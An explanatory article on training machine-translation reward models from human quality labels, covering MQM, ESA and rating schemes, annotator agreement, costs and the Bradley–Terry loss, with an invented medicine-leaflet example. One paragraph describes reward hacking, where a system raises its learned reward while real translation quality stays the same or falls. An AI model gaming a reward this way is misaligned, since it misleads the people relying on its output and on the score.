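# Reward models for machine translation built from human quality labels

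## How human judgements of translations become a training signal

Machine translation systems learn mainly from large collections of sentences paired with trusted translations. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also tried to train them on human judgements of machine translations. Annotators mark the errors in a translation, rate it, or say which of two they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and further training then adjusts the translation system so that its output scores higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of chat assistants use it too. Those developers usually have to build a reward model from scratch, whereas translation researchers already had human quality labels that they had been collecting for years to compare systems.

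### What a system learns from reference translations

A translation system of the current kind is a neural network that writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the source text $x$ and the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token goes onto the end of the translation, either the most probable one or a random draw, and the step repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of $m$ tokens is the product of the steps:

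$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the system viewed as a probability distribution over translations. A candidate is a translation sampled from the policy.

Supervised fine-tuning on parallel text takes a source together with a trusted translation, the reference, and changes $\theta$ so that the reference becomes more probable. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of $-\log p_\theta$ over the reference's tokens, each predicted from the correct tokens before it. An invented line from a German medicine leaflet shows what this leaves out: *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht auf nüchternen Magen ein.* The reference is "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach." Four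 candidates might be:

| | Candidate | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | Do not take the tablets without eating first. | None |
| B | Do not take the tablet on an empty stomach. | Singular for plural |
| C | Do not take the tablets on a sober stomach. | Wrong sense of *nüchtern*, which can also mean "sober" |
| D | Take the tablets on an empty stomach. | The "not" is missing, so the advice is reversed |

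A patient would hardly notice B, would stumble over C and could be harmed by D, but cross-entropy has no term for these differences. Suppose the network gives the reference's first word, "Do", a probability of 0.9. The loss at that position is $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105, whether the other 0.1 goes to "Never", which opens a perfectly good translation, or to "Take", which opens D. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes the neural system that replaced Google's phrase-based one, notes more generally that wrong outputs never occur in this kind of training, so the objective does not explicitly rank one wrong output above another. With enough parallel text, a network will still learn that *nicht* calls for a negative, since nearly every reference has one. But it learns this as one regularity among many, with no extra weight for the harm a mistake could do.

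A second gap is between training and use. During supervised training, the network predicts each token from the reference's preceding tokens, but in use it predicts from its own, including any mistakes, so errors can accumulate. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also pointed out a problem with an earlier remedy, which mixed the network's own words into the training input but kept the reference as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

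References are still needed. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) tuned NLLB-200, an open multilingual model, in two ways on the same sentences, once with references and once with only the source text and a learned reward. Tuning with the reward improved on the untuned model in all 13 languages tested, measured by character and word overlap with references. Three passes of supervised fine-tuning did better on average, though mostly by small margins. The gap was larger for Arabic, where supervised fine-tuning gained 1.27 points and the reward-based method gained 0.10. Most work therefore uses rewards as a second stage after supervised training.

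### From labels to a reward model

First, people label existing translations by marking error spans (as in the MQM scheme), rating each translation, or accepting or rejecting it. A reward model then learns to predict these labels from the text. Finally, the translation system produces candidate translations of new source texts, the reward model scores them, and each update to the system's parameters $\theta$ makes high-scoring candidates more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

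Much of the vocabulary comes from the older field of evaluating translation systems. A quality metric is any program that scores a translation. Many metrics compare the candidate with a reference translation. A quality-estimation (QE) model is a metric that uses the source and the candidate but no reference, so it can be applied to any text. Either kind becomes a reward model when a translation system is trained to score higher on it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models are largely the same technology, developed by communities that seldom cite each other.

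Most reward models return a scalar reward, one number for the whole translation. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) uses a common construction, replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The training labels for a reward model can be ratings or preference pairs. A preference pair is two translations of the same source with a label marking which is better, such as B and D from the leaflet with B marked as better.

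Training uses a reward model rather than the labels themselves because the labels cover so few of the possible translations. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculated that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token sentences. Almost all are gibberish, but even the sensible ones far outnumber what anyone could read. Tuning also changes the system, so it soon writes sentences that nobody has labelled. If it writes "Eat something before you take the tablets", training needs a score for that sentence immediately, and the judgements of A to D don't include one.

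Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared training a translation system directly on human ratings with training it on a reward model fitted to the same ratings. Sixteen students rated 800 German–English translations of TED talks on a five-point scale. The starting system scored 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations. Training directly on the ratings raised the score to 27.5, and training on the reward model raised it to 28.1. The comparison is not quite clean, because Kreutzer and colleagues also fitted the reward model to 90,000 translations scored automatically against references, to stop it overfitting. Its advantage therefore did not come from the human labels alone. It is perhaps more striking that the reward model helped at all, since its scores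 had a rank correlation of only about 0.22 (ignoring the sign) with an edit-based error measure on held-out translations.

### The objective

Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of candidate $y$ given source $x$, and $D$ for the collection of source texts. Tuning then looks for

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

which is the average reward of the translations the system would produce, weighted by how likely it is to produce each. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026), a paper on speech translation, puts the contrast with supervised fine-tuning compactly: one maximises the log-probability of a given reference, the other the expected reward of the policy's own samples.

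*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) gives a toy example in terms of losses, which become rewards when the sign is flipped. Suppose a sentence has only three possible translations, with rewards 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A system that gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises the expected reward to 0.83. Training here needs only a number for each candidate, without a reference translation as the target, and the differences between the numbers show which errors are more serious.

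Real sentences have too many possible translations to sum over, so training samples a few and treats them as representative. Shen and colleagues drew up to 100 per sentence, Google's 2016 system used 15, and the TED experiment used 5. The reward can be any black box, even one with no usable derivative, because the calculation differentiates only the system's probabilities. Sampling does require a decent starting point, because a network with random parameters would have to produce a good translation by chance before any reward could reinforce it. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with a network already trained on references and moved away from it gradually.

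The formula accounts for translation quality only through $r$, which is a prediction. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad translation, producing more of that kind is a correct solution to the problem as stated. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. Gehrmann connects it with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reward hacking remains a problem in translation, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) is an attempt to reduce it in multilingual systems.

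### From word overlap to learned metrics

The first rewards in neural translation used no human judgement beyond the reference translation. In 2015 Ranzato's group and Shen's both used BLEU or a similar metric as the reward. In Shen and colleagues' Chinese–English tests BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points, and two evaluators comparing 100 sentences blind preferred the tuned system about 54% of the time and the untuned one about 23%. A year later, tuning Google's English–French system raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters' average score went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Google left the step out of its experiments on production data. The human comparison covered only 500 sentences and the BLEU gain was small, so the result does not prove that the reward was at fault, but the leaflet shows how it could be. Google's reward, GLEU, is calculated by counting the sequences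 of one to four words that candidate and reference share, dividing by the total in each, and keeping the lower fraction. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the dangerous translation, D, scores highest at 0.73, followed by B at 0.67, C at 0.63 and the faultless A at 0.47. Nguyen and colleagues simulated human raters by making sentence-level BLEU scores coarser, noisier and more skewed, and found that training still worked under realistic amounts of noise. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tested real feedback, using 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles from eBay. On a sample of 1,000 titles the users' stars had no correlation with experts' ratings, and training on the stars gave the same BLEU as training on randomised ones. Clicks worked better as a signal. When the team rewarded words that matched the search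 query of the user who had clicked on the title, the share of matching words rose to about 68%, from 63% for a system trained on the same kind of titles without that reward, though BLEU barely changed.

Human-based rewards became practical because careful labels were available, most of them from the yearly evaluation campaigns of the WMT translation conference. Metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on human quality annotations, and researchers soon reused them as rewards. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that COMET and its reference-free version worked better as rewards than BLEU, with gains on overlap metrics as well as neural ones. The reference-free reward worked surprisingly well, and it removed the need for a human translation of every training sentence. Google's translation team now trains its open TranslateGemma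 models with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on five rewards together (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). One reward is a QE model that predicts a penalty between 0 and 25, on the same scale as MQM scores. Another, trained on MQM annotations from WMT 2020 to 2023, marks individual errors. A third still measures overlap by comparing characters with a reference, which another model usually wrote. Coverage is still uneven across languages. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues checked their rewards on graded sets of translations in Yoruba, the metric trained on human ratings followed the quality order less closely (a correlation of 0.81, ignoring the sign) than a plain measure of similarity in meaning between source and translation (0.94). They attributed this to the metric's poor calibration for languages that are scarce in its training data.

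## Collecting error tags, ratings and accept-or-reject judgements

The WMT campaigns compare systems by averaging hundreds of judgements for each, so mistakes in single judgements largely cancel out. Because a reward model has to score individual translations, it depends much more on what each label records and on whether another annotator would have given the same label.

### Marking errors with MQM

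Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) started as a general catalogue of translation errors that users could trim or extend. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues set out the version that most later work on metrics follows. They hired professional translators to annotate the output of leading WMT 2020 systems, along with several human translations, for English–German and Chinese–English.

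An annotator works through a document one segment at a time, a segment being one or more sentences. For each error, the annotator highlights the words at fault and picks a category and a severity. The main categories are:

- accuracy (mistranslation, omission, addition, text left untranslated)
- fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters)
- terminology
- style
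- locale conventions, such as the format of dates and currencies

An error is major if it could confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. It is minor if a reader would notice it without being misled. A neutral mark records a personal preference. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst if there are more. The Non-translation category covers a whole segment that is so garbled that annotators can't identify separate errors, or that is unrelated to the source.

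Each error then carries a penalty:

| Severity | Category | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over the annotators, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. To choose the weights, Freitag and colleagues fixed a minor error at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it best balanced stable system rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, not because it estimates how much harm a major error does. The general MQM guidelines had suggested 10 for a major error and 100 for a critical one, but Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because what counts as critical often depends on how people will use the text.

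Another line from the invented medicine leaflet shows the arithmetic: *Bewahren Sie die angebrochene Flasche im Kühlschrank auf und verbrauchen Sie sie innerhalb von 14 Tagen.* A correct English version is "Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator and use it up within 14 days." From here on, the letters A to D stand for four translations of this sentence:

| | Translation | Marked errors | Penalty |
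|---|---|---|---|
| A | Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator and use it up within 14 day. | "day": minor, grammar | 1 |
| B | Store the opened bottle in the freezer and use it up within 14 days. | "freezer": major, mistranslation | 5 |
| C | Store the broken bottle in refrigerator and use it up within 14 day. | "broken": major, mistranslation; missing "the" and "day": minor, grammar | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
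| D | Conservez le flacon ouvert au réfrigérateur et utilisez-le dans les 14 jours. | Whole segment: Non-translation | 25 |

D is good French, but the reader needs English. The annotator instructions mention garbled and unrelated text but not the wrong language, so annotators have to interpret how to penalize it. An annotator who treated the whole sentence as one major mistranslation would give it a penalty of 5, the same as B.

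### Ratings, rankings and corrections

Other procedures collect less information. In direct assessment (DA), the annotator reads a translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100, and only that number is recorded. Scalar quality ratings use fewer levels and describe them in words. On Freitag and colleagues' scale from 0 to 6, for example, 4 means that the translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes, and 2 means that significant parts are missing. Since 2022, WMT has put similar descriptions along the 0–100 slider.

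A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a translation. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) collected written remarks alongside ratings for English–Malayalam, a language pair with no earlier data of this kind. Three annotators rated each of 5,000 translations and added a short remark in their own words, such as "Missed some parts". These remarks give a model some information about the reasons for a rating and take less work than marking error spans.

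Error span annotation (ESA) combines marking errors with rating the translation. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ask annotators to highlight every error and label it minor or major, without assigning a category, and to click on a special tag if something is missing. The annotators then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100, with the marked errors still in view. This rating is the official score. Kocmi and colleagues prefer it to a sum of penalties because a sum grows with the length of the text. For example, a passage with two major errors has 10 penalty points, and the same passage printed twice has 20, though the translation is no worse.

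ESA data also provide a check on the MQM weights, because every annotator both marks errors and gives an overall rating. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weight at which summed errors best matched the ratings, and found that a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This is close to the weight of 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for a different reason. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators annotated nearly 50,000 system outputs with ESA for WMT 2024.

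In side-by-side ranking, an annotator sees two translations of the same source. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) used five options, from "much better" for one translation through "about the same" to "much better" for the other. They also tested a hybrid in which annotators see two translations together and mark MQM errors in both.

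For an acceptability judgement, the annotator learns what the translation is for, reads it and decides yes or no on whether it is good enough. In post-editing, the annotation is a translator's corrected version of the output. Software can align the two versions, count the changes and tag each word of the original output as OK or BAD. Sindhujan and colleagues derived such tags for four Indian languages, partly because three of the languages had ratings but no written remarks.

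### What each label loses

The next table gives the results for translations A to D under several procedures. The translations and ratings are invented. The two accept-or-reject columns assume that annotators' decisions match a limit of 5 penalty points in one column and 1 in the other.

| | MQM penalty | Rating (0–100) | Accept up to 5 points? | Accept up to 1 point? | Word edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
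| A | 1 | 90 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | 5 | 50 | Yes | No | 1 |
| C | 7 | 40 | No | No | 3 |
| D | 25 | 0 | No | No | 13 |

The ratings preserve the order of the four translations and show roughly how far apart they are in quality, but a score of 50 doesn't identify "freezer" as the error. A reward model would have to infer that by comparing many rated translations. Annotators can also interpret the scale differently. The ESA tutorial teaches them to give 80 to "The dog walked outside" when the German has the dog running, and 20 to "The dog stayed inside". Someone with that tutorial in mind might rate B well below 50. D is even harder to rate, because ESA describes a score of 100 as meaning and grammar completely consistent with the source, and the French sentence fits that description if it is read literally.

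Accept-or-reject labels lose more information, and what they lose depends on the cut-off. With the lenient limit, A and B look equally good, although a patient who follows B may freeze a medicine that must not be frozen. With the strict limit, B, C and D look equally bad, so one wrong word counts the same as a text the reader can't understand. For training on preference pairs, the MQM penalties order all six pairs among the four translations, while the lenient labels order only four and the strict labels three. B would also get opposite labels in two projects that used these different cut-offs, even if every annotator was careful.

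A and B would score the same on post-editing, since each needs one changed word. Post-editing measures correction effort, which is useful to an agency but only loosely related to harm. Ranking would put A above B and C above D, but a simple choice between two translations wouldn't show that C and D differ far more than A and B. If both translations in a pair were as bad as C, one could still be preferred.

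MQM records the most detail, but it also misses some differences between translations. Without a critical severity level, B loses 5 points for "freezer" and would lose the same for misleading the reader about the colour of the bottle's cap. Annotators also stop at five errors, so a translation with six major errors and one with nine both lose 25 points.

### How far annotators agree

None of these labels is very repeatable for single segments. Tan and Monz (2025) report in *ReMedy* that agreement between annotators on WMT's MQM data, measured by Kendall's tau, is typically between 0.2 and 0.45. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs that two people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means the two agree on 60% of pairs and 0.45 means they agree on 72.5%, compared with 50% by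 chance.

Tan and Monz cite two sources for the range. Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Are References Really Needed?*, calculated tau between the English–German annotators in Freitag and colleagues' data. They treated the result as a ceiling for automatic metrics, and most of their own metrics, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.36, already fell within the annotators' range. Song and colleagues reported Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Their values for ordinary MQM were 0.22 for Chinese–English and 0.23 for English–German. The range therefore combines tau for one language pair with a different statistic whose values happen to be similar. Studies often measure agreement differently, and *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) lists three earlier ones that each used their own method. Small differences between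 published figures therefore mean little, but agreement is low in all of these studies.

Kreutzer and colleagues found that people agreed with each other about as much when they rated single translations as when they compared two. In their study, 16 students rated 800 TED translations one at a time, and another 14 chose between the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Alpha between raters was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs. Adjusting for each person's habit of rating high or low raised the first figure to 0.28, and no such adjustment exists for pairs. The team also showed some items twice to measure how consistent people were with themselves. Consistency was higher for pairs, at 0.51 against 0.40 for ratings, but with so few raters the difference could be chance.

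Selecting raters affected agreement more than the choice of format did. After Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the least self-consistent people, agreement rose to 0.51 among the remaining eight who gave ratings and to 0.39 among the remaining five who judged pairs. The raters' comments help explain why neither format was clearly better. People giving ratings struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to judge long sentences with very few but essential errors, while those judging pairs had trouble when the two translations were similar, or similarly bad.

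Song and colleagues' results with professional translators fit this. Plain side-by-side ranking had an alpha of 0.24 in both language pairs, hardly above ordinary MQM. Marking errors side by side raised it to 0.25 for Chinese–English and 0.36 for English–German. The main benefit was that annotators treated repeated errors more consistently. When two translations contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately marked the same span in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. A and C share the error "14 day", so an annotator who noticed it only in C would give A a perfect score. Such slips give different scores to equally good translations, and separate annotation produced far fewer ties (7% of Chinese–English pairs, against 17% with side-by-side marking). Some of the improvement may have come from practice,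 since the separate annotations date from 2023 and the others from 2024.

The evidence that ESA is more reliable than MQM is mixed. Kocmi and colleagues ran both on English–German texts from WMT 2023, with output from 12 systems and one human translation. Scores from two groups of annotators using ESA had a rank correlation of 0.25, against 0.12 for two groups using MQM. But one of the MQM groups was WMT's own, which used different software and marked about six times as many errors per segment, so the comparison is unfair to MQM. When annotators repeated their work two months later, linear correlation with their first scores was higher for ESA (0.40 against 0.19), but rank correlation was higher for MQM (0.21 against 0.15), although the paper describes ESA as better on every measure.

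In the repeat test, annotators were especially inconsistent about where errors were located. An MQM annotator marked at least part of the same span both times in only about 30% of cases, and also chose the same severity and subcategory in only 8%. This inconsistency matters for methods that turn marked spans into rewards for individual words.

Some disagreement arises because annotators overlook errors. Kocmi and colleagues planted random words in some translations, and MQM annotators failed to mark the planted words about a quarter of the time. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had annotators review and edit existing annotations, and found that quality improved mostly because the second pass caught errors that the first had missed. Other disagreement is harder to remove. Lommel, Burchardt and Popović found that people differ over what the problem in a translation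 is, what caused it and how to fix it, and suggested that this affects all judgement of translations, whether or not anyone measures it. Clearer instructions can help a little. Popović (2021), in *Agree to disagree*, compared annotators who looked for errors of meaning, errors of comprehension or an unspecified mixture, and concluded that a clear criterion can improve agreement.

Averaging over many segments hides most of this noise. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, ESA and the team's own MQM annotations each ranked about 95% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM scores, but on single segments their correlations with those scores were only 0.19 to 0.25. Labels that rank systems very well can therefore still be noisy training examples.

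### What the labels cost

According to Freitag and colleagues' summary of the general MQM guidelines, annotation costs about one US dollar per segment with three annotators, though the cost varies a lot. Their own collection covers 34,180 translated segments, so it would have cost roughly $34,000 by that estimate.

ESA is cheaper than MQM because it is faster and its annotators need less specialised skills. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, the typical annotator spent 34 seconds on a segment under ESA and 49 under MQM. The MQM specialists also earned double the hourly wage, so an MQM segment cost nearly three times as much. Song and colleagues estimate that side-by-side ranking costs about a third less than MQM.

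A simple rating costs less than an MQM annotation, but ratings vary so much that researchers need many of them. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as rating it. In Song and colleagues' summary of earlier work, direct assessment becomes reliable at 15 or more judgements per item. Even at a tenth of the price, 15 ratings cost more than one MQM annotation. The campaigns collected far fewer ratings than that. In WMT 2020, after quality control, the average segment had 0.47 ratings for English–German and 0.86 for Chinese–English. This was enough to compare systems, but most individual scores came from only one rater.

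### Choices that carry over into training

Freitag and colleagues' comparison shows how much rankings depend on who labels the translations. In the WMT 2020 Chinese–English evaluation, crowd workers ranked a human translation last, below all eight machine systems, while professionals using MQM ranked it above all eight. The crowd workers were also at a disadvantage because they compared each output with a reference instead of reading the Chinese. But when both groups used the same 0–6 scale, the crowd still ranked this translation seventh out of ten and the professionals ranked it second.

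Crowd workers also seem to prefer literal translations. One of the English–German human translations was a paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded a reference as freely as they could. It came last of ten in the WMT ratings but third under MQM, behind the other two human translations. A reward model trained on the WMT ratings would probably learn to score free translations lower, and tuning would then push the system towards word-for-word translation. For some languages, however, trained MQM annotators are too expensive or don't exist.

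Freitag and colleagues told annotators to judge each translation in the context of its document, accepting wording that looks odd on its own but fits the document and marking any that the context makes wrong. If the rest of the leaflet uses "vial", for instance, "bottle" in translation A could count as inconsistent terminology. Judging in context makes the labels more accurate, but it causes problems if the reward model later receives only the single sentence, because the reason for the penalty is missing from its input.

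It also helps if one person judges all the versions of a source, because annotators differ in strictness. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the most lenient of six annotators gave an average penalty of 3.50 and the strictest 6.27, though they judged similar amounts of output from the same systems. If a strict annotator judged the better of two translations and a lenient one judged the worse, the gap between the scores would shrink or even reverse. Freitag and colleagues therefore had each annotator mark all ten versions of a document. When that isn't possible, researchers can rescale each person's scores to a common average and spread, as Rei and colleagues did before averaging the scores of three annotators. In older data, the systems often weren't even judged on the same sources. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, note that WMT's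 main evaluations from 2020 to 2023 did not have people judge all systems on the same inputs, whereas those of 2024 and 2025 did. The earlier years therefore have fewer usable examples for comparing translations of the same source.

Finally, the labelled translations may differ from the ones the reward model will score. Freitag and colleagues chose mostly top systems, so very bad output is rare in their data. Non-translation made up 0.2% of the marked errors for English–German and even less for Chinese–English. A model trained on these labels will have seen almost nothing like D. Yet fluent text in the wrong language is a known failure, and *Remedy-R* (2025), which trains a metric on the same annotations, tests for it. Tan and Monz cite earlier findings that such metrics are less reliable on poor translations from unfamiliar domains than on good WMT entries. Kreutzer and colleagues avoided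 part of the problem by collecting ratings for output from their own systems, but this requires new labels for every project, and the system's output becomes less like the rated translations as tuning continues.

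## Training a model on pairs of better and worse translations

A reward model can learn from preference pairs even if nobody compared two translations side by side. The WMT campaigns have published large collections of MQM penalties and ratings, and researchers turn them into pairs by comparing the scores of different translations of the same source. Tan and Monz trained their metric, ReMedy, this way.

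### Turning ratings into pairs

The first step is to group the rated translations by source, because a score gap between translations of different sentences would partly reflect which sentence was harder to translate. A source with $n$ translations gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the four translations of the refrigerator sentence give six pairs, and a source with ten translations gives 45. The next step is to discard pairs whose score gap is too small to trust. For direct assessment, Tan and Monz require a gap of 25 points on the 0–100 scale because they consider translations closer than that equally good. For MQM, they require only 0.1 points on the 0–25 scale, because MQM is finer and even a punctuation error can matter.

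| Pair, better one first | MQM gap | Rating gap | Passes the 25-point rule? | Pair from accept-or-reject labels (limit of 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 40 | Yes | No |
| A, C | 6 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| A, D | 24 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| B, C | 2 | 10 | No | Yes |
| B, D | 20 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| C, D | 18 | 40 | Yes | No |

The 25-point rule removes only the pair B and C. Suppose B really is 10 points better than C, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The gap between the ratings combines both errors, so its error has a standard deviation of about 21 points. Without a threshold, about 32% of such pairs would get the wrong label. With the threshold, about 71% of them are dropped, and about 17% of the rest have the wrong label. The threshold makes the labels more accurate but removes most of the close comparisons, even though a translation system's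 own candidates are often close in quality.

The MQM threshold removes little besides exact ties. An annotator who marked "14 day" in C but missed it in A would change the gap between their scores by one point, ten times the threshold. The quality of MQM pairs therefore depends much more on careful annotation than on filtering.

Discarding ties also means that the model is never trained on pairs labelled as equally good, so its training data doesn't teach it that "use it up within 14 days" and "finish it within 14 days" deserve the same score. *Remedy-R*, the successor to ReMedy, leaves out ties too, and its training set of about 60,000 pairs comes entirely from the WMT 2020 MQM data.

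Subtracting one translation's score from the other's removes differences in raters' strictness only if the same person scored both. This is the case in Freitag and colleagues' MQM data, but crowdsourced ratings for translations of the same source can come from different people. Tan and Monz use the raw ratings for both kinds of data. They cite earlier work in which rescaling each rater's scores improved accuracy on single segments but could worsen the ranking of whole systems.

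Acceptability judgements give a pair whenever one translation of a source passed and another failed. With the lenient limit, the pair of B and C counts as much as the pair of A and D, and there is no score gap to show that B and C were close in quality. A source yields no pairs if it has only one translation, or if its translations all passed or all failed.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links these labels to numerical scores. It gives each translation a positive strength $s$ and assumes that A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Since a neural network can output any number, positive or negative, the reward $r$ stands for the logarithm of the strength, so that $s = e^r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

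$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a half-trained model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the model's probability that A is better is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69. Training looks for the parameters that make all the labels together as probable as possible. If the pairs count as independent, this means maximising the product of their probabilities, or equivalently minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. For a better translation $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ of source $x$, the loss is

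$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

For A and B, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the model had swapped the two rewards, the label would have had a probability of 0.31 and the loss would have been 1.17.

The derivative of the loss pushes A's reward up and B's down with equal strength. That strength is one minus the probability the model gives the label, which is 0.31 here, and it falls below 0.05 when A's reward is 3 higher than B's. The pairs that influence training most are therefore those the model still ranks against their label or only slightly in favor of it, including any that are mislabeled.

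The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give a loss of 0.37, and the model could add 100 to the reward of every translation of one source and nothing to those of another without changing the loss. So a reward of 1.2 doesn't show whether A is good enough to print, and training with this loss doesn't make rewards for different sources comparable. This does little harm if later tuning compares candidates for the same source, because any amount the model adds to all their rewards cancels out.

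*Remedy-R* tries to restore the missing information. The model writes a short analysis of two translations and then scores each from 0 to 100. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for ranking the translations in the same order as the human scores. If the reward depended only on order, scores of 100 and 99 would earn full reward even if the human scores were 100 and 0. The reward for a correct order is therefore reduced according to how far the model's two scores are from the human ones.

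ReMedy is a pretrained multilingual language model with the usual single-number output. It takes the source, a translation and a reference as input, with the reference field left empty for reference-free scoring. It is trained on pairs of translations, but the finished model can score one at a time. Pairwise classifiers such as MT-RANKER, by contrast, only predict which of two translations is better, so they need a separate run for every pair of candidates.

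### Taking the size of the gap into account

The basic loss treats all pairs alike, although D is far worse than A and C is only slightly worse than B. Tan and Monz add a margin $m$ equal to the difference between the two human ratings, $h^+ - h^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)$$

The loss is now small only when the reward gap is well above the margin, so a pair with a large quality difference needs a large reward gap.

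The margin's effect depends on the scale of the ratings. On the raw MQM scale, A and B are 4 points apart. Subtracting that margin from their reward gap of 0.8 gives −3.2, which raises the loss from 0.37 to 3.24. A and D are 24 points apart, but ReMedy's training also keeps rewards near the range from −3 to 3, within which no gap can exceed 6. Every pair from direct assessment would have the same problem, because their ratings differ by at least 25 points. When the margin is so much larger than the possible reward gap, the gradient on that gap stays near its maximum size whatever the margin is, so the margin no longer separates large rating differences from small ones.

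Dividing the ratings by the length of their scale would avoid this. A and B would then have a margin of 4/25, or 0.16, and a loss of 0.42. Tan and Monz define the margin with raw ratings and don't mention rescaling them. But the ratings they used may have been on a smaller scale, because adding the margin increased the standard deviation of their model's rewards only from 0.50 to 0.63. Such a small increase would be surprising with margins of 4 or 24. Anyone reimplementing the loss has to determine the scale first.

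### Keeping the scores from growing

The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero. Widening the score gap between A and B from 0.8 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.05, and a gap of 6 lowers it to about 0.002. If annotators had compared A and B many times and chosen A in 69% of cases, a gap of 0.8 would fit best and a wider one would raise the total loss. With a single label per pair, nothing stops the gap from widening. According to Tan and Monz, the problem is worse for translations because they often differ only slightly, and the model has to magnify those differences to separate them.

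When Tan and Monz trained with this loss alone, the rewards rose to an average of 17.18. The loss favours a wider gap between the two translations' scores but doesn't constrain their overall level. Tan and Monz explain that the model lowers its loss by raising all scores, but this can't be quite right, because raising both scores equally leaves the loss unchanged.

Their remedy is a penalty on rewards outside the range from −3 to 3:

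$$L_{\text{range}} = \max(r-3,\,0)^2 + \max(-3-r,\,0)^2$$

The full loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.1 times the average of this penalty. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 add nothing to the loss, whereas a reward of 17.18 adds about 20. Tan and Monz chose limits of −3 and 3 because about 90% of the logistic function's total rise occurs between them. Rewards can still exceed these limits. The largest ReMedy model, with 9 billion parameters, gave most English–German translations from WMT 2022 rewards between 4 and 6.

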